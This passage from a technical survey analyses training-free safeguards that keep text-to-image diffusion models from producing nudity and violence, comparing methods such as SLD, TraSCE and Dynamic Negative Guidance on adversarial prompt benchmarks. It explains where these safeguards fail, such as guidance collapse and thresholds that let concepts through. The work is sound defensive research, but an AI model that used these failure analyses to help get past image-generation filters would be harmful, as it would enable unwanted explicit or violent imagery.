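1. It extracts evidence from the current predictions. With SLD, the difference between the prompt's prediction and the unsafe concept's serves as unsafe evidence, and ε_p − ε_∅ as evidence of what to preserve.
2. It scores each candidate correction for its agreement with the unsafe evidence, the agreement of its preservation direction with the evidence of what to preserve, the overlap between the correction and that direction, and the share of the image it affects.
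3. It selects one of three routes: a direct correction, a balanced correction that protects wanted content, or release, which adds nothing to the underlying safeguard.
4. It constructs the correction for that route.
5. It sets the strength of the correction and fades it out near the end of the run.

The fourth stage deals with entanglement directly. Let v be the correction, which the safeguard subtracts, and h the direction to preserve. The balanced route takes out part of v that lies along h:

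ũ = v − γ · (v · h / ‖h‖²) · h

The factor γ grows with the cosine between the correction and h and reaches 1 when that cosine is 0.56. In an invented example with h = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 1), the cosine is 0.45 and γ is 0.80, so the corrected vector is (0.1, 1). Subtracting it removes a fifth as much wanted content as subtracting v would, and pushes equally against the other component.

DSC also uses the cosine of 0.56 as an upper limit, rejecting any candidate with a larger overlap. If it rejects them all, it selects release. It would therefore add no correction for v = (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71. The method handles moderate entanglement but leaves the most severe cases to the original safeguard. The fade-out is less adaptive than the general description suggests, because it begins after 72 per cent of the steps regardless of the image, unless the method has selected release.

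On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with adversarial nudity prompts, the attack success rates in per cent and the quality scores on ordinary captions were:

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD with DSC | 8.9 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 32.68 | 28.65 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 20.95 | 30.36 |

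DSC added 0.16 seconds per image to SAFREE's 4.94. Its advantage held under human judgement as well as automated detection. Five doctoral students labelled the MMA-Diffusion images without knowing which method had made them. They judged 13.1 per cent unsafe for SAFREE with DSC and 47.9 per cent unsafe for SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow, which steers away from reference images early in the run.

Gains were smaller on CoPro, a set of prompts that covers seven categories of harmful content. Adding DSC to SAFREE lowered the average probability of an inappropriate image from 15.3 to 8.8 per cent according to the standard classifier, but only from 13.0 to 10.7 per cent according to human annotators. With SLD, the classifier's figure for violence fell from 21.7 to 19.0 per cent, so the broad concept was again harder to suppress.

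None of these tests isolates entanglement. A direct test would vary how much wanted and unwanted content overlap in the prompts and measure how much of each survives. The closest evidence is an ablation on MMA-Diffusion that replaced one stage at a time with SAFREE's default behaviour. The attack success rate rose from 16.7 per cent to between 39.4 and 49.2 per cent, depending on the stage. The five increases add up to 138 percentage points, but the complete method improves on SAFREE by only 43. The stages evidently depend on one another, so the ablation cannot show how much of the gain comes from protecting wanted content.

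### Reference images and words chosen during sampling

An operator can also specify the concept with pictures. Safe Denoiser, an earlier method by a team that included two of the three researchers behind Safety-Guided Flow, changes the course of sampling with the help of unsafe reference images. A short calculation shows what such images can supply. Let q be the probability that the noisy image will turn out unsafe. The estimated clean image x̂_0 is an average over all possible outcomes, so it divides into a safe and an unsafe part:

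x̂_0 = (1 − q) · x̂_safe + q · x̂_unsafe

Solving for the safe part gives

x̂_safe = x̂_0 + [q/(1 − q)] · (x̂_0 − x̂_unsafe)

The sampler already has x̂_0, and reference images can provide an estimate of x̂_unsafe without any words. The correction is one ninth of the difference between the two at q = 0.1 and the whole difference at q = 0.5.

Reference images avoid the gap between human and model vocabulary, but they may not cover the whole concept. If the references for violence show only battlefields, they do little to steer sampling away from a domestic assault. The inverted embedding has the same weakness because it also depends on examples. It compresses them into one vector, while a method that compares the current image with each reference can respond to the nearest one. Words are much easier to change, and they don't require the operator to store harmful images.

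*Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models* (Chang, Kim and Choi, 2025) keeps the negative prompt in words but uses a second model to generate them while the image forms. At ten of the 50 sampling steps, the method estimates the clean image and passes it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that can describe pictures in text. This model lists anything inappropriate it detects, and this text becomes the negative prompt until the next query. The words can be as narrow as a single body part, and they can disappear once the problem is gone. The negative prompt's weight is separate from the guidance scale.

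The comparison is with a fixed negative prompt under the same kind of rule, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success rates are in per cent:

| Negative prompt | Weight | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7.5 | 20.0 | 29.8 | 20.4 | 0.313 |
| Fixed | 15 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.296 |
| Chosen during sampling | 7.5 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 31.0 | 0.312 |
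| Chosen during sampling | 15 | 8.4 | 22.5 | 9.9 | 0.311 |
| Chosen during sampling | 25 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 0.311 |

At weights of 7.5 and 15, the fixed prompt suppressed nudity better on all three sets. At a weight of 20, it did better on P4D and UnlearnDiff, but its attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell was slightly higher, at 2.5 per cent against 1.1 for the chosen words. The advantage of the chosen words is that ordinary images kept their CLIP score at every weight, presumably because the vision-language model identified nothing in them to put in the negative prompt. An operator can therefore raise the weight to 25 without much effect on harmless requests. Chang and colleagues also claim that some setting of their method is at least as good as every fixed setting on both safety and quality, but their own figures contradict this. The fixed prompt at a weight of 15 has a lower attack success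 rate than any setting of the new method on all three sets, although its CLIP score is also lower.

The queries also increase the time per image to 29.7 seconds, from 12.0 with a fixed negative prompt and 8.0 with none. The vision-language model can detect a problem only once it is visible. The step numbers probably count down from 50. If so, the first query comes about five steps into the run, and the layout starts to form during those steps without any negative prompt.

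## Changing the fallback and localising the correction

Some adversarial prompts get past the plain rule because it falls back on ε_n when the prompt and the negative prompt lead to the same prediction. Starting from the unconditional prediction ε_∅ removes that failure, but the correction still applies to the whole of every image, including images unrelated to the forbidden concept. Researchers have therefore tried to localise the correction in two ways. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) localises by position, correcting only some of the numbers in the latent. Jain and colleagues' TraSCE localises by similarity, correcting the whole latent but mainly at steps where the prompt and the negative prompt lead to nearly the same prediction.

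### Correcting parts of the latent

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, subtract a safety term γ from the guidance difference:

ε̂ = ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_∅ − γ)

γ = μ ⊙ (ε_n − ε_∅) + mν

The symbol ⊙ means that each number in the concept direction, ε_n − ε_∅, gets its own weight from μ. The term mν carries over part of the earlier corrections. To set the weights, SLD takes the difference D = ε_p − ε_n and looks at its value D_i at each position i:

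μ_i = min(1, κ·|D_i|) if D_i < b, and μ_i = 0 otherwise

Here κ is a safety scale and b a threshold. (The paper prints a maximum in place of the minimum, but its text describes clipping the weight at 1, which requires a minimum.)

The threshold is meant to select the positions where the prompt leads towards the unwanted concept. Koulischer and colleagues describe SLD as active only where the two predictions overlap. The formula does not guarantee this, because it compares b with the signed difference D, not its size. In an invented example, the unconditional prediction is 0 at two positions, the concept's prediction is 1 and −1, and the prompt's prediction is 0.5 and −0.5. The prompt goes halfway towards the concept at both positions, but D is −0.5 at the first and 0.5 at the second. With b = 0.025, SLD corrects only the first position. At s = 7.5 and without momentum, the result is (−3.75,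 −3.75), which points away from the concept at the first position and strongly towards it at the second.

Two further devices limit how much the picture changes. During a warm-up period at the start of sampling, SLD applies no correction, so that the layout can form undisturbed. Momentum then strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way, through a running average ν that the sampler updates at each step:

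ν ← ρν + (1 − ρ)γ

The average already accumulates during the warm-up. If the masked concept direction g = μ ⊙ (ε_n − ε_∅) stayed constant, ν would settle at γ, so γ = g + mγ, or γ = g/(1 − m). With m = 0.5, momentum would eventually double the push.

Schramowski and colleagues proposed four settings and tested them on I2P, their set of 4,703 prompts collected from Stable Diffusion users, with ten images per prompt. An image counted as inappropriate if Q16 or the nudity detector NudeNet flagged it.

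| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale κ | Threshold b | Momentum m | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% |

The classifiers flagged 39 per cent of images from unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 18 per cent of those generated with a negative prompt. Their false positive rate is about 9 per cent, so SLD's maximum setting may have left few inappropriate images. FID rose from 14.43 without SLD to 18.76 at that setting, although human raters judged the SLD image at least as good as the original 64 per cent of the time.

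Koulischer and colleagues don't use position-by-position weights in their method because deriving negative guidance from known distributions gives one weight for the whole image. The concept direction already varies across the latent, since it should be small wherever the unwanted concept would change nothing, and a mask is an additional heuristic.

### Collapsing the guidance on purpose

TraSCE stands for Trajectory Steering for Concept Suppression. It keeps the unconditional-anchored rule and adds a step that deliberately makes the prompt's prediction and the negative prompt's prediction more alike. At each step of sampling, the algorithm does the following:

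1. The network makes three predictions from the noisy image x_t: ε_∅, ε_p and ε_n.
2. The sampler computes the alignment gap δ = ‖ε_p − ε_n‖ and the loss L = −exp(−δ²/2σ²).
3. It shifts the noisy image in the direction that lowers the loss: x̂_t = x_t − λ∇L.
4. It combines the three predictions by the anchored rule: ε̂ = ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_n).
5. It removes noise from the shifted image: x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x̂_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε̂].

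Under the anchored rule, the guided prediction lies at a distance of sδ from ε_∅, so a collapse returns the unconditional prediction.

Anchoring alone does not stop prompts that express the concept more strongly than the negative prompt does. The shift in the third line deals with these cases by shrinking δ. The user's prompt affects the guided prediction only through the term s(ε_p − ε_n), whose length is sδ, so the prompt loses influence as δ shrinks. Jain and colleagues describe this as turning a failure of the plain rule into a controlled fallback.

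The algorithm does not recompute the predictions after shifting the image, so the fourth line still uses the old gap. The smaller gap takes effect at the next step, when the network makes its predictions from an image that includes the shift.

Differentiating the loss shows when the shift is large. Let J be the Jacobian of ε_p − ε_n, the matrix that records how each number in this difference responds to a small change in each number of x_t. The chain rule gives

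∇L = (1/σ²) · exp(−δ²/2σ²) · Jᵀ(ε_p − ε_n)

Without the Jacobian, the gradient has length δ · exp(−δ²/2σ²)/σ², where σ determines which gaps count as small. Jain and colleagues use σ = 1 for nudity, √0.5 (about 0.71) for violence and objects, and √0.125 (about 0.35) for artistic styles.

| Gap δ | σ = 1 | σ = √0.5 | σ = √0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
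| 2 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shift is largest at δ = σ and fades on both sides. It fades at large gaps because the exponential closes the gate, which protects ordinary prompts, and at very small gaps because little is left to shrink. These figures describe only the gate, and the Jacobian can make the same gap move the image more or less. The gate is also partly open for harmless requests. In the measurements on benign prompts, the gap was below 1.0 at a tenth of the steps.

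Jain and colleagues also tried minimising δ² directly. Before multiplication by the Jacobian, the gradient of δ² has length 2δ, so at δ = 3 it is 6, compared with 0.03 for the gated version. Minimising δ² therefore acts most strongly on the prompts least related to the concept. In their sample images, it interfered with harmless requests such as a motorcycle parked in front of a garage.

The loss is low whenever the two predictions match, even if they match because the noisy image already shows the concept so clearly that the wording no longer matters. The formula does not prevent the shift from moving an image towards that state, where the unconditional prediction would complete the image with the concept in it. Experiments would be needed to show whether this happens often.

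### What each change contributes

Jain and colleagues tested anchoring and steering separately on the three Ring-A-Bell nudity sets, each with 95 prompts. The table shows attack success rates in per cent and FID on ordinary captions.

| Rule | Steering | 77 tokens | 38 tokens | 16 tokens | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | 17.89 | 28.42 | 34.74 | 18.33 |
| Plain | yes | 10.63 | 10.63 | 13.82 | 18.45 |
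| Unconditional-anchored | no | 4.21 | 10.52 | 11.57 | 18.59 |
| Unconditional-anchored | yes | 1.05 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 17.41 |

On the 16-token set, about 13 attacks succeeded with steering alone and 11 with anchoring alone, a difference too small to rank the two changes. With both, two attacks succeeded. If the changes worked independently, the combination would leave 34.74 × 0.40 × 0.33, or about 4.6 per cent, which is four or five images. The result is compatible with the changes working independently, and the sets are too small to show that they reinforce each other.

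It is surprising that steering works under the plain rule, since that rule returns the negative prompt's own prediction when the gap is zero. The toy calculation offers an explanation. If a is the share of the concept direction in the prompt's prediction, the plain rule's total towards the concept is 1 + s(a − 1). At s = 7.5 and a = 1.5 the total is 4.75, and closing the gap lowers it to 1. Steering should therefore help when a is above 1 and hurt when a is below 1. Its large benefit on all three sets suggests that many successful attacks had a above 1, which also fits the finding that more attacks succeeded at a higher guidance scale.

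Another possibility is that the shift disrupts the images. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that many adversarial prompts are close to random text and that TraSCE can produce less coherent images from them than other safeguards do. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports that NudeNet and Q16 frequently classify the meaningless noise of a failed generation as safe. Some attacks counted as prevented might therefore have produced only ruined images. FID would not reveal this, because it was computed on ordinary captions.

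A simpler gate would use a fixed threshold τ, applying ordinary guidance when δ is at least τ and the anchored rule when δ is smaller. Jain and colleagues tried four thresholds. The 38-token set is the safest basis for comparison because the labels of the other two sets seem to be swapped in this test.

| Gate | Attack success, 38 tokens | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 15.79% | 19.64 |
| Threshold 1.0 | 15.79% | 18.54 |
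| Threshold 1.5 | 8.42% | 16.51 |
| Threshold 3.0 | 0.00% | 25.18 |
| Anchored rule at every step | 10.52% | 18.59 |
| TraSCE | 2.10% | 17.41 |

No threshold for the hard gate matches TraSCE on both measures. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate's shape, because the hard gate drops the negative prompt at large gaps and never steers, while TraSCE applies the anchored rule at every step and gates only the extra shift.

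The result at τ = 3.0 is also odd. A hard gate with a high enough threshold would apply the anchored rule at every step, but this gate stopped more attacks than the anchored rule and damaged images far more. Jain and colleagues blame abrupt switching between the two rules during a run. If they are right, the damage should disappear at higher thresholds, which they did not try.

They also replaced the steering step with the gradient of NudeNet, applied to the estimated clean image. Combined with the plain rule, this reduced the attack success rate on the 16-token set to 19.14 per cent, compared with 13.82 per cent for steering, and FID rose to 51.67. A detector trained on finished images evidently guides noisy ones poorly, at least when the sampler follows its gradient directly.

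### Time and lost objects

Jain and colleagues measured an average of 5.45 seconds per image for the plain rule on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 50 steps on an A100 graphics processor. The anchored rule took 6.80 seconds, about the same as SLD, because both require a third prediction per step. Steering raised the total to 14.29 seconds, because computing the gradient means working backwards through the network at every step, which takes longer than the extra prediction. On a faster processor with a larger model, FLUX.1-dev, TraSCE increased the time from 29.62 to 47.58 seconds.

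Operators could save most of that time by skipping the gradient wherever the gate is nearly closed. The exponential is already known once the sampler has ε_p and ε_n, and at σ = 1 the exponential is about 0.01 for a gap of 3. Jain and colleagues suggest similar ways to save time, such as running the steering step only occasionally or only after a detector has raised an alarm, but leave them to future work.

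The gate protects ordinary prompts only from the steering step. The anchored rule still applies at full strength to every request, which can make permitted objects less recognisable. In the test with ten ImageNet objects, the researchers forbade each object in turn and also requested the other nine. With TraSCE, the image classifier recognised the forbidden objects in 0.06 per cent of the pictures, against 19.4 per cent under the plain rule. But it recognised the other nine objects in only 55.8 per cent of their pictures, against 78.2 per cent without a negative prompt.

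Negative prompting itself causes almost all of this loss, since the figure had already fallen to 56.9 per cent under the plain rule. With "French horn" as the forbidden object, recognition of the other objects fell from 75.8 to 58.0 per cent under the plain rule and to 54.9 per cent under TraSCE. A plausible reason is that the concept direction for a French horn may also include whatever distinguishes a clear photograph of a single object from an average training image, and subtracting that harms a picture of a church too.

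Jain and colleagues describe TraSCE as minimally invasive based on a few sample images. In one, with "koala" as the negative prompt, TraSCE left a sloth in a bow tie almost unchanged, while SLD and another safeguard distorted the animal. The object test, which covers far more images, contradicts that description for short prompts. The unchanged FID on ordinary captions does not establish that TraSCE is minimally invasive, because FID compares whole sets of images and can stay low when individual pictures no longer show what the user asked for.

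Two methods that edit the weights, UCE and RECE, avoided the loss. Recognition of the other objects stayed at 79.8 per cent with UCE and 78.5 per cent with RECE. Both use an explicit list of concepts to preserve, which TraSCE lacks. Recognition fell to 63.2 per cent with ESD, which also changes the weights.

### Why Safe Latent Diffusion stops less than a plain negative prompt

In Jain and colleagues' comparison on the 16-token nudity set, SLD does worse than the plain rule, even though it also starts from the unconditional prediction and so should share the anchored rule's advantage. The attack success rate for SLD is 91.58 per cent with the medium setting, 61.05 with the strong one and 42.11 with the maximum, compared with 34.74 for the plain rule and 11.57 for anchoring without steering.

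The design explains the poor results of the milder settings. In a 50-step run, the medium setting leaves the first ten steps uncorrected, and guidance in those steps did the most to prevent nudity in the experiments with reference images. After that, the threshold exempts parts of the latent from correction. If the values of D scatter evenly around zero, a threshold of zero exempts about half of them, whatever the prompt.

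The weight κ·|D_i| also causes a problem, because it shrinks as the two predictions converge. A gap of 0.1, spread over the 16,384 numbers of the latent, corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.0008 at each position. The weak setting multiplies this by 200, so it applies only about 16 per cent of the correction. When the gap is zero, the weight is also zero, and SLD without momentum becomes ordinary guidance towards the forbidden concept at the full scale of 7.5, whereas the plain rule would at least return ε_n.

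None of this accounts for the maximum setting. It has no warm-up period, and its threshold of 1.0 exempts few positions. At a gap of 1.0, the typical difference of 0.008 multiplied by 5,000 is about 39, so clipping sets nearly every weight to 1. With μ = 1 everywhere, the formula becomes

ε̂ = ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_∅ − (ε_n − ε_∅) − mν) = ε_∅ + s(ε_p − ε_n) − smν

which is the anchored rule with an additional push from momentum. Schramowski and colleagues themselves remark that the maximum setting often behaves like a negative prompt. Given the same words, it should suppress nudity at least as well as the anchored rule, yet it lets through more than three times as many attacks.

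The most likely explanation is the wording of the negative prompts. Jain and colleagues used eight terms for nudity. SLD's default text has twenty terms, from hate and theft to weapons and cruelty, but only "sexual" and "nudity" clearly concern nudity. Suppose the direction for this list contains a share x of the direction for nudity. With momentum doubling the push, the total towards nudity is 7.5(a − 2x), while the plain rule with well-chosen terms gives 7.5a − 6.5. SLD is then weaker whenever x is below about 0.43.

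Two results support this reading. In Schramowski and colleagues' own test, SLD and the negative prompt used the same text, and SLD's maximum setting did better on the sexual prompts, with 6 per cent of images flagged against 12 per cent. SLD's maximum setting also did better on violent prompts, where Jain and colleagues' negative prompt was only "violence, blood". It had 40.4 per cent of images flagged, against 50.0 for TraSCE and 94.8 for the plain rule, both of which used those two words. A list that includes suffering, weapons and brutality helps against violence but hurts against nudity.

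Kil and colleagues likewise argue that a single text for many harms produces a direction too coarse for precise removal.

This explanation is still an inference, because Jain and colleagues took the Ring-A-Bell nudity figures for SLD from the paper that introduced those prompts and do not state which words SLD used. Running SLD's maximum setting with the eight nudity terms would settle the question. If the attack success rate stayed near 42 per cent, the cause would have to be the momentum or some detail of the implementation.

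### How safe is the unconditional prediction?

Anchoring assumes that ε_∅ is a safe fallback. Jain and colleagues call it neutral and conservative because it does not depend on the possibly adversarial prompt. They did not measure what the model generates from an empty prompt.

The unconditional prediction comes from the same network as the prompted one, trained on the same images. The training set of Stable Diffusion 1.4 included more than 2.3 billion image-caption pairs from the web. According to Schramowski and colleagues, the model's developers kept the images that the dataset's creators had marked as possibly inappropriate. Training with empty captions then taught the network to predict noise in images of every kind, including nude ones. Safe Denoiser relies on this when it separates the safe part of a prediction from the unsafe part. As *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion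 Models* (2026) explains, the method also assumes that safe images far outnumber unsafe ones.

Several measurements give an idea of the proportions, though none of them used an empty prompt.

| Source | Prompts for Stable Diffusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* | Single terms such as "soccer ball" | 1.76% of images triggered the built-in safety filter |
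| *Fake it till you make it* | Names of 100 ImageNet classes | Some nudity in two classes, "sarong" and "ski mask" |
| *Erasing with Precision* | "model, an oil painting" | Nude figure in about 13% of images |
| Schramowski and colleagues | A country's name followed by "body" | Nudity in about 36% of images |

The figure from *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) comes closest to a base rate, since most of its terms have nothing to do with people. It is still rough, because the filter blocked some harmless pictures, missed some sexual ones and does not check for violence. In *Fake it till you make it* (2022), the nudity for "ski mask" appeared only with certain backgrounds. The result in *Erasing with Precision* (2025) and the one for country names come from prompts that already suggest a body, and they show how sharply the rate rises when an image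 will contain a person.

That rise matters because the unconditional prediction, ε_∅, depends on the noisy image, though not on the prompt. Suppose that 2 per cent of a model's unprompted pictures are nude, and that the noisy image at some step is 100 times as likely to have come from a nude picture as from a non-nude one. The odds of a nude result are then 100 × 2/98, or about 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. A sampler that falls back on ε_∅ at the first step should produce nude pictures about as rarely as an empty prompt does, but one that falls back after an adversarial prompt has shaped a figure will tend to complete that figure.

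The low success rates of attacks on TraSCE suggest that late collapse is not the usual outcome on the Ring-A-Bell prompts. On the 1,000 adversarial prompts in MMA-Diffusion, 16.6 per cent of attacks still succeeded, and Jain and colleagues warn against treating the method as a complete guarantee. Researchers could test the premise directly by generating images from an empty prompt and having people inspect them. If the true rate is near 2 per cent, about 3,000 images would be enough to estimate it to within half a percentage point. They could also stop adversarial runs at various steps, continue them with ε_∅ alone, and count how many end in nudity.

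Developers can make the fallback safer by filtering the training data. Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers removed sexual images before training, and in Schramowski and colleagues' test, the share of images showing nudity for prompts with country names fell from 36 to 12 per cent. The text encoder also changed, so the filter may not explain the whole drop. For the sexual prompts in I2P, the share of flagged images fell only from 35 to 29 per cent.

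Even a perfectly safe fallback discards the request. At δ = 0 the sampler receives no information from the prompt, so the content of the image depends on the noise. The user loses nothing when the prompt is a string of random tokens, but a user with a legitimate request that resembles the forbidden concept, such as an advertisement for underwear, is in effect refused without being told.

### Falling back on a named substitute

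Kil and colleagues replace the neutral fallback with a specific one and localise the correction in both senses. Their method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance, divides a broad concept into families, for instance naked bodies and sexual acts. For each family, the operator supplies keywords, example images and a safe substitute such as "clothed person".

At each step, the method first measures the cosine between ε_p − ε_∅ and the direction of the broad concept. Once the cosine exceeds a threshold, the correction switches on and stays on for the rest of the run. The method then uses cross-attention to locate each family in the latent, with the keywords as one probe and the example images as another, so that it can also detect content that the prompt only hints at. It assigns every position to the family with the strongest response, which gives a mask M_f for each family, and adds to ordinary guidance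 the correction

s_h · Σ_f M_f ⊙ (ε_safe,f − ε_harm,f)

where ε_safe,f and ε_harm,f are the predictions for the substitute and for the unwanted family, and s_h sets the strength. The unconditional prediction cancels out of this difference. If the prompt's prediction equals ε_harm,f, the mask is 1 and s_h equals s, the result at that position is

ε_∅ + s(ε_harm,f − ε_∅) + s(ε_safe,f − ε_harm,f) = ε_∅ + s(ε_safe,f − ε_∅)

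which is ordinary guidance towards a clothed person. Outside the masks, the sampler continues to follow the user's prompt. A collapse that would make TraSCE abandon the request thus changes only the region in question.

This method requires more preparation and computation. The operator has to anticipate the families and choose a sensible substitute for each, although Kil and colleagues report that even simple sets of labels remain effective. With three families, the correction needs six predictions per step in addition to ε_∅ and ε_p.

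The switch can also miss a concept that a prompt expresses at full strength, because unrelated detail in the prompt can lower the cosine below the threshold. In the notation of the toy calculation, with a concept direction of length 1 and unrelated content of length r, the cosine is a/√(a² + r²). For a = 1, it falls from 0.71 at r = 1 to 0.32 at r = 3.

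## Matching the strength of the push to the evidence of the concept

A switch like the one in Example-Based Spatial Guidance turns a correction on or off, but the evidence that triggers it doesn't affect the correction's strength. Several other methods adjust the strength at every step according to the estimated probability that the unwanted concept is forming. The argument for them starts from the distribution of images that a constant push implies.

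### The distribution behind a constant push

The sign-flipped rule subtracts a fixed multiple λ of the concept direction, ε_n − ε_∅, from the unconditional prediction. By Bayes' rule, the concept direction corresponds to the gradient of log p(c|x), where p(c|x), the concept posterior, is the probability that image x belongs to the unwanted concept c. The sampler therefore follows

∇ log p(x) − λ · ∇ log p(c|x)

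which is the score of a density proportional to p(x)/p(c|x)^λ.

Like Liu and colleagues' target for NOT, this density divides by p(c|x) and so gives some harmless images more weight than others. If two images are equally common and have concept posteriors of 0.01 and 0.0001, the second has 100 times the density of the first at λ = 1 and 10 trillion times at λ = 6.5. An operator who only wants to exclude the concept would target p(x)(1 − p(c|x)), which multiplies each image's ordinary probability by the chance that it is free of the concept. For these two images the factors are 0.99 and 0.9999, about 1 per cent apart.

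To see where the push acts, suppose that every image is a single number. Half the images come from a harmless cluster centred on 4 and half from a concept cluster centred on 0, both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient of log p(c|x) is then −4(1 − p(c|x)). The table compares the push away from the concept at λ = 1 with the push that p(x)(1 − p(c|x)) requires.

| Position | Concept posterior | Constant rule | Push required by p(x)(1 − p(c\|x)) |
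|---|---|---|---|
| 0, centre of the concept cluster | 0.9997 | 0.001 | 4.0 |
| 2, halfway | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4, centre of the harmless cluster | 0.0003 | 4.0 | 0.001 |

The constant rule barely pushes in the middle of the concept cluster and pushes hardest among the harmless images. There it moves the peak of the density from 4 to 8, four standard deviations from the centre of the images the model learned. At λ = 6.5, the peak is at 30.

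In some cases the density does not exist. Koulischer and colleagues warn that p(x)/p(c|x)^λ may not be normalisable, because a good classifier should give a posterior near zero over large regions. A function is not normalisable if its total is infinite, since no constant can then scale it to 1. In the example, this happens at λ = 1 once the variance of the harmless cluster is at least twice that of the concept cluster. At λ = 6.5, a variance about 15 per cent larger is enough. This case is realistic because "everything else" is usually more varied than one concept.

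But a guided sampler may not reach its nominal target. To do so, it would have to follow the score of the target with the right amount of noise added at each step. Adding noise replaces the factor 1/p(c|x)^λ with its average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, but this average differs from the value the rule uses. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from a clean image with a posterior of 0.01 or one with a posterior of 0.99. The average posterior is 0.5, so at λ = 1 the rule uses 1/0.5 = 2, whereas the average of the two reciprocals is about 50. The sampler also takes a finite number of steps, so it returns a picture even when the target density has an infinite total. Koulischer and colleagues caution against reading too much into low-dimensional failures, since constant negative guidance has proved useful in practice.

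The factor 1 − p(c|x) does not have this problem. The posterior averaged over the possible clean images equals the posterior of the noisy image, so the average of 1 − p(c|x) is 1 minus the noisy image's posterior. Choi and colleagues derive this in an appendix. A sampler with perfect predictions, a perfect posterior and small enough steps would therefore sample from p(x)(1 − p(c|x)).

### Dynamic Negative Guidance

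Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG), the method proposed by Koulischer and colleagues, aims at this second density. Its score has an extra term, which the chain rule turns into something a diffusion model can compute:

∇ log(1 − p(c|x)) = −[p(c|x)/(1 − p(c|x))] · ∇ log p(c|x)

Written in noise predictions, with an adjustable strength λ₀, the rule is

ε̂ = ε_∅ − λ₀ · [p(c|x)/(1 − p(c|x))] · (ε_n − ε_∅)

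The only change from the sign-flipped rule is the factor in square brackets, the posterior odds. At λ₀ = 1 the weight on the concept direction is:

| Concept posterior | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

The odds are the same factor, q/(1 − q), that separates the safe part of the estimated clean image from the unsafe part. At λ₀ = 1, DNG is therefore equivalent to following an imaginary prompt for "everything but c". At other values of λ₀, the target becomes p(x)(1 − p(c|x))^λ₀, and the rule no longer matches the noised target exactly, because averaging powers does not give the same result as raising the average to a power.

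A diffusion model does not output p(c|x), so DNG estimates it during sampling. Each reverse step draws the next image from a Gaussian. Let μ_∅ be the centre of that Gaussian according to the unconditional prediction, μ_n its centre according to the negative prompt's prediction, and σ_t its standard deviation. Once the sampler has drawn x_{t−1}, it updates the estimate by comparing how well each centre predicted the result:

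log p(c|x_{t−1}) = log p(c|x_t) + (‖x_{t−1} − μ_∅‖² − ‖x_{t−1} − μ_n‖²) / 2σ_t²

For instance, let σ_t = 1, μ_∅ = 0 and μ_n = 0.2 in one dimension, with a current estimate of 0.1. If the sampler draws 0.5, which is closer to μ_n than to μ_∅, the estimate is multiplied by e^0.08 and rises to 0.108. If it draws −0.5, the estimate is multiplied by e^−0.12 and falls to 0.089. The calculation uses predictions the sampler has already made, so it needs no further passes through the network, but it does need a starting value, the prior p(c).

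The raw estimate tends to fall much faster than it rises. The unconditional model can denoise every kind of image, so its centre is never far off, whereas a model that has learned only cats can be badly wrong about a truck. Koulischer and colleagues therefore multiply the difference by a "temperature" below 1, usually about 0.2, and add a small offset that raises the estimate when the two predictions are similar. They also keep the estimate within fixed limits, because repeated multiplication could take it above 1 and make the odds meaningless.

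The CIFAR-10 settings use a prior of 0.01 and a λ₀ of about 5, so the weight starts at 0.05 and doesn't reach 1 until the posterior reaches 1/6. The push is therefore weak at the start, when the layout forms. This protects ordinary pictures, but the evidence on time windows suggests that a safeguard against nudity has to act early.

For text-to-image models, Koulischer and colleagues replace the unconditional prediction with the prompt's prediction:

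ε̂ = ε_p − λ_t(ε_n − ε_p)

where λ_t is the changing weight. Rearranged, this is ε_n + (1 + λ_t)(ε_p − ε_n), the plain rule with a guidance scale that varies from step to step. It is therefore still open to guidance collapse, no matter how high the estimated posterior is.

### Tests of Dynamic Negative Guidance

In a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where the posterior has an exact formula, DNG at λ₀ = 1 gave the same distribution as positive guidance towards the wanted clusters, which the sign-flipped rule failed to reproduce. Koulischer and colleagues also generated 100,000 points without guidance and compared the estimated posterior with the exact value at each step, separately for points that ended inside and outside the forbidden cluster. The two values agreed closely on average, but the forbidden cluster was well separated from the others, which makes classification easy.

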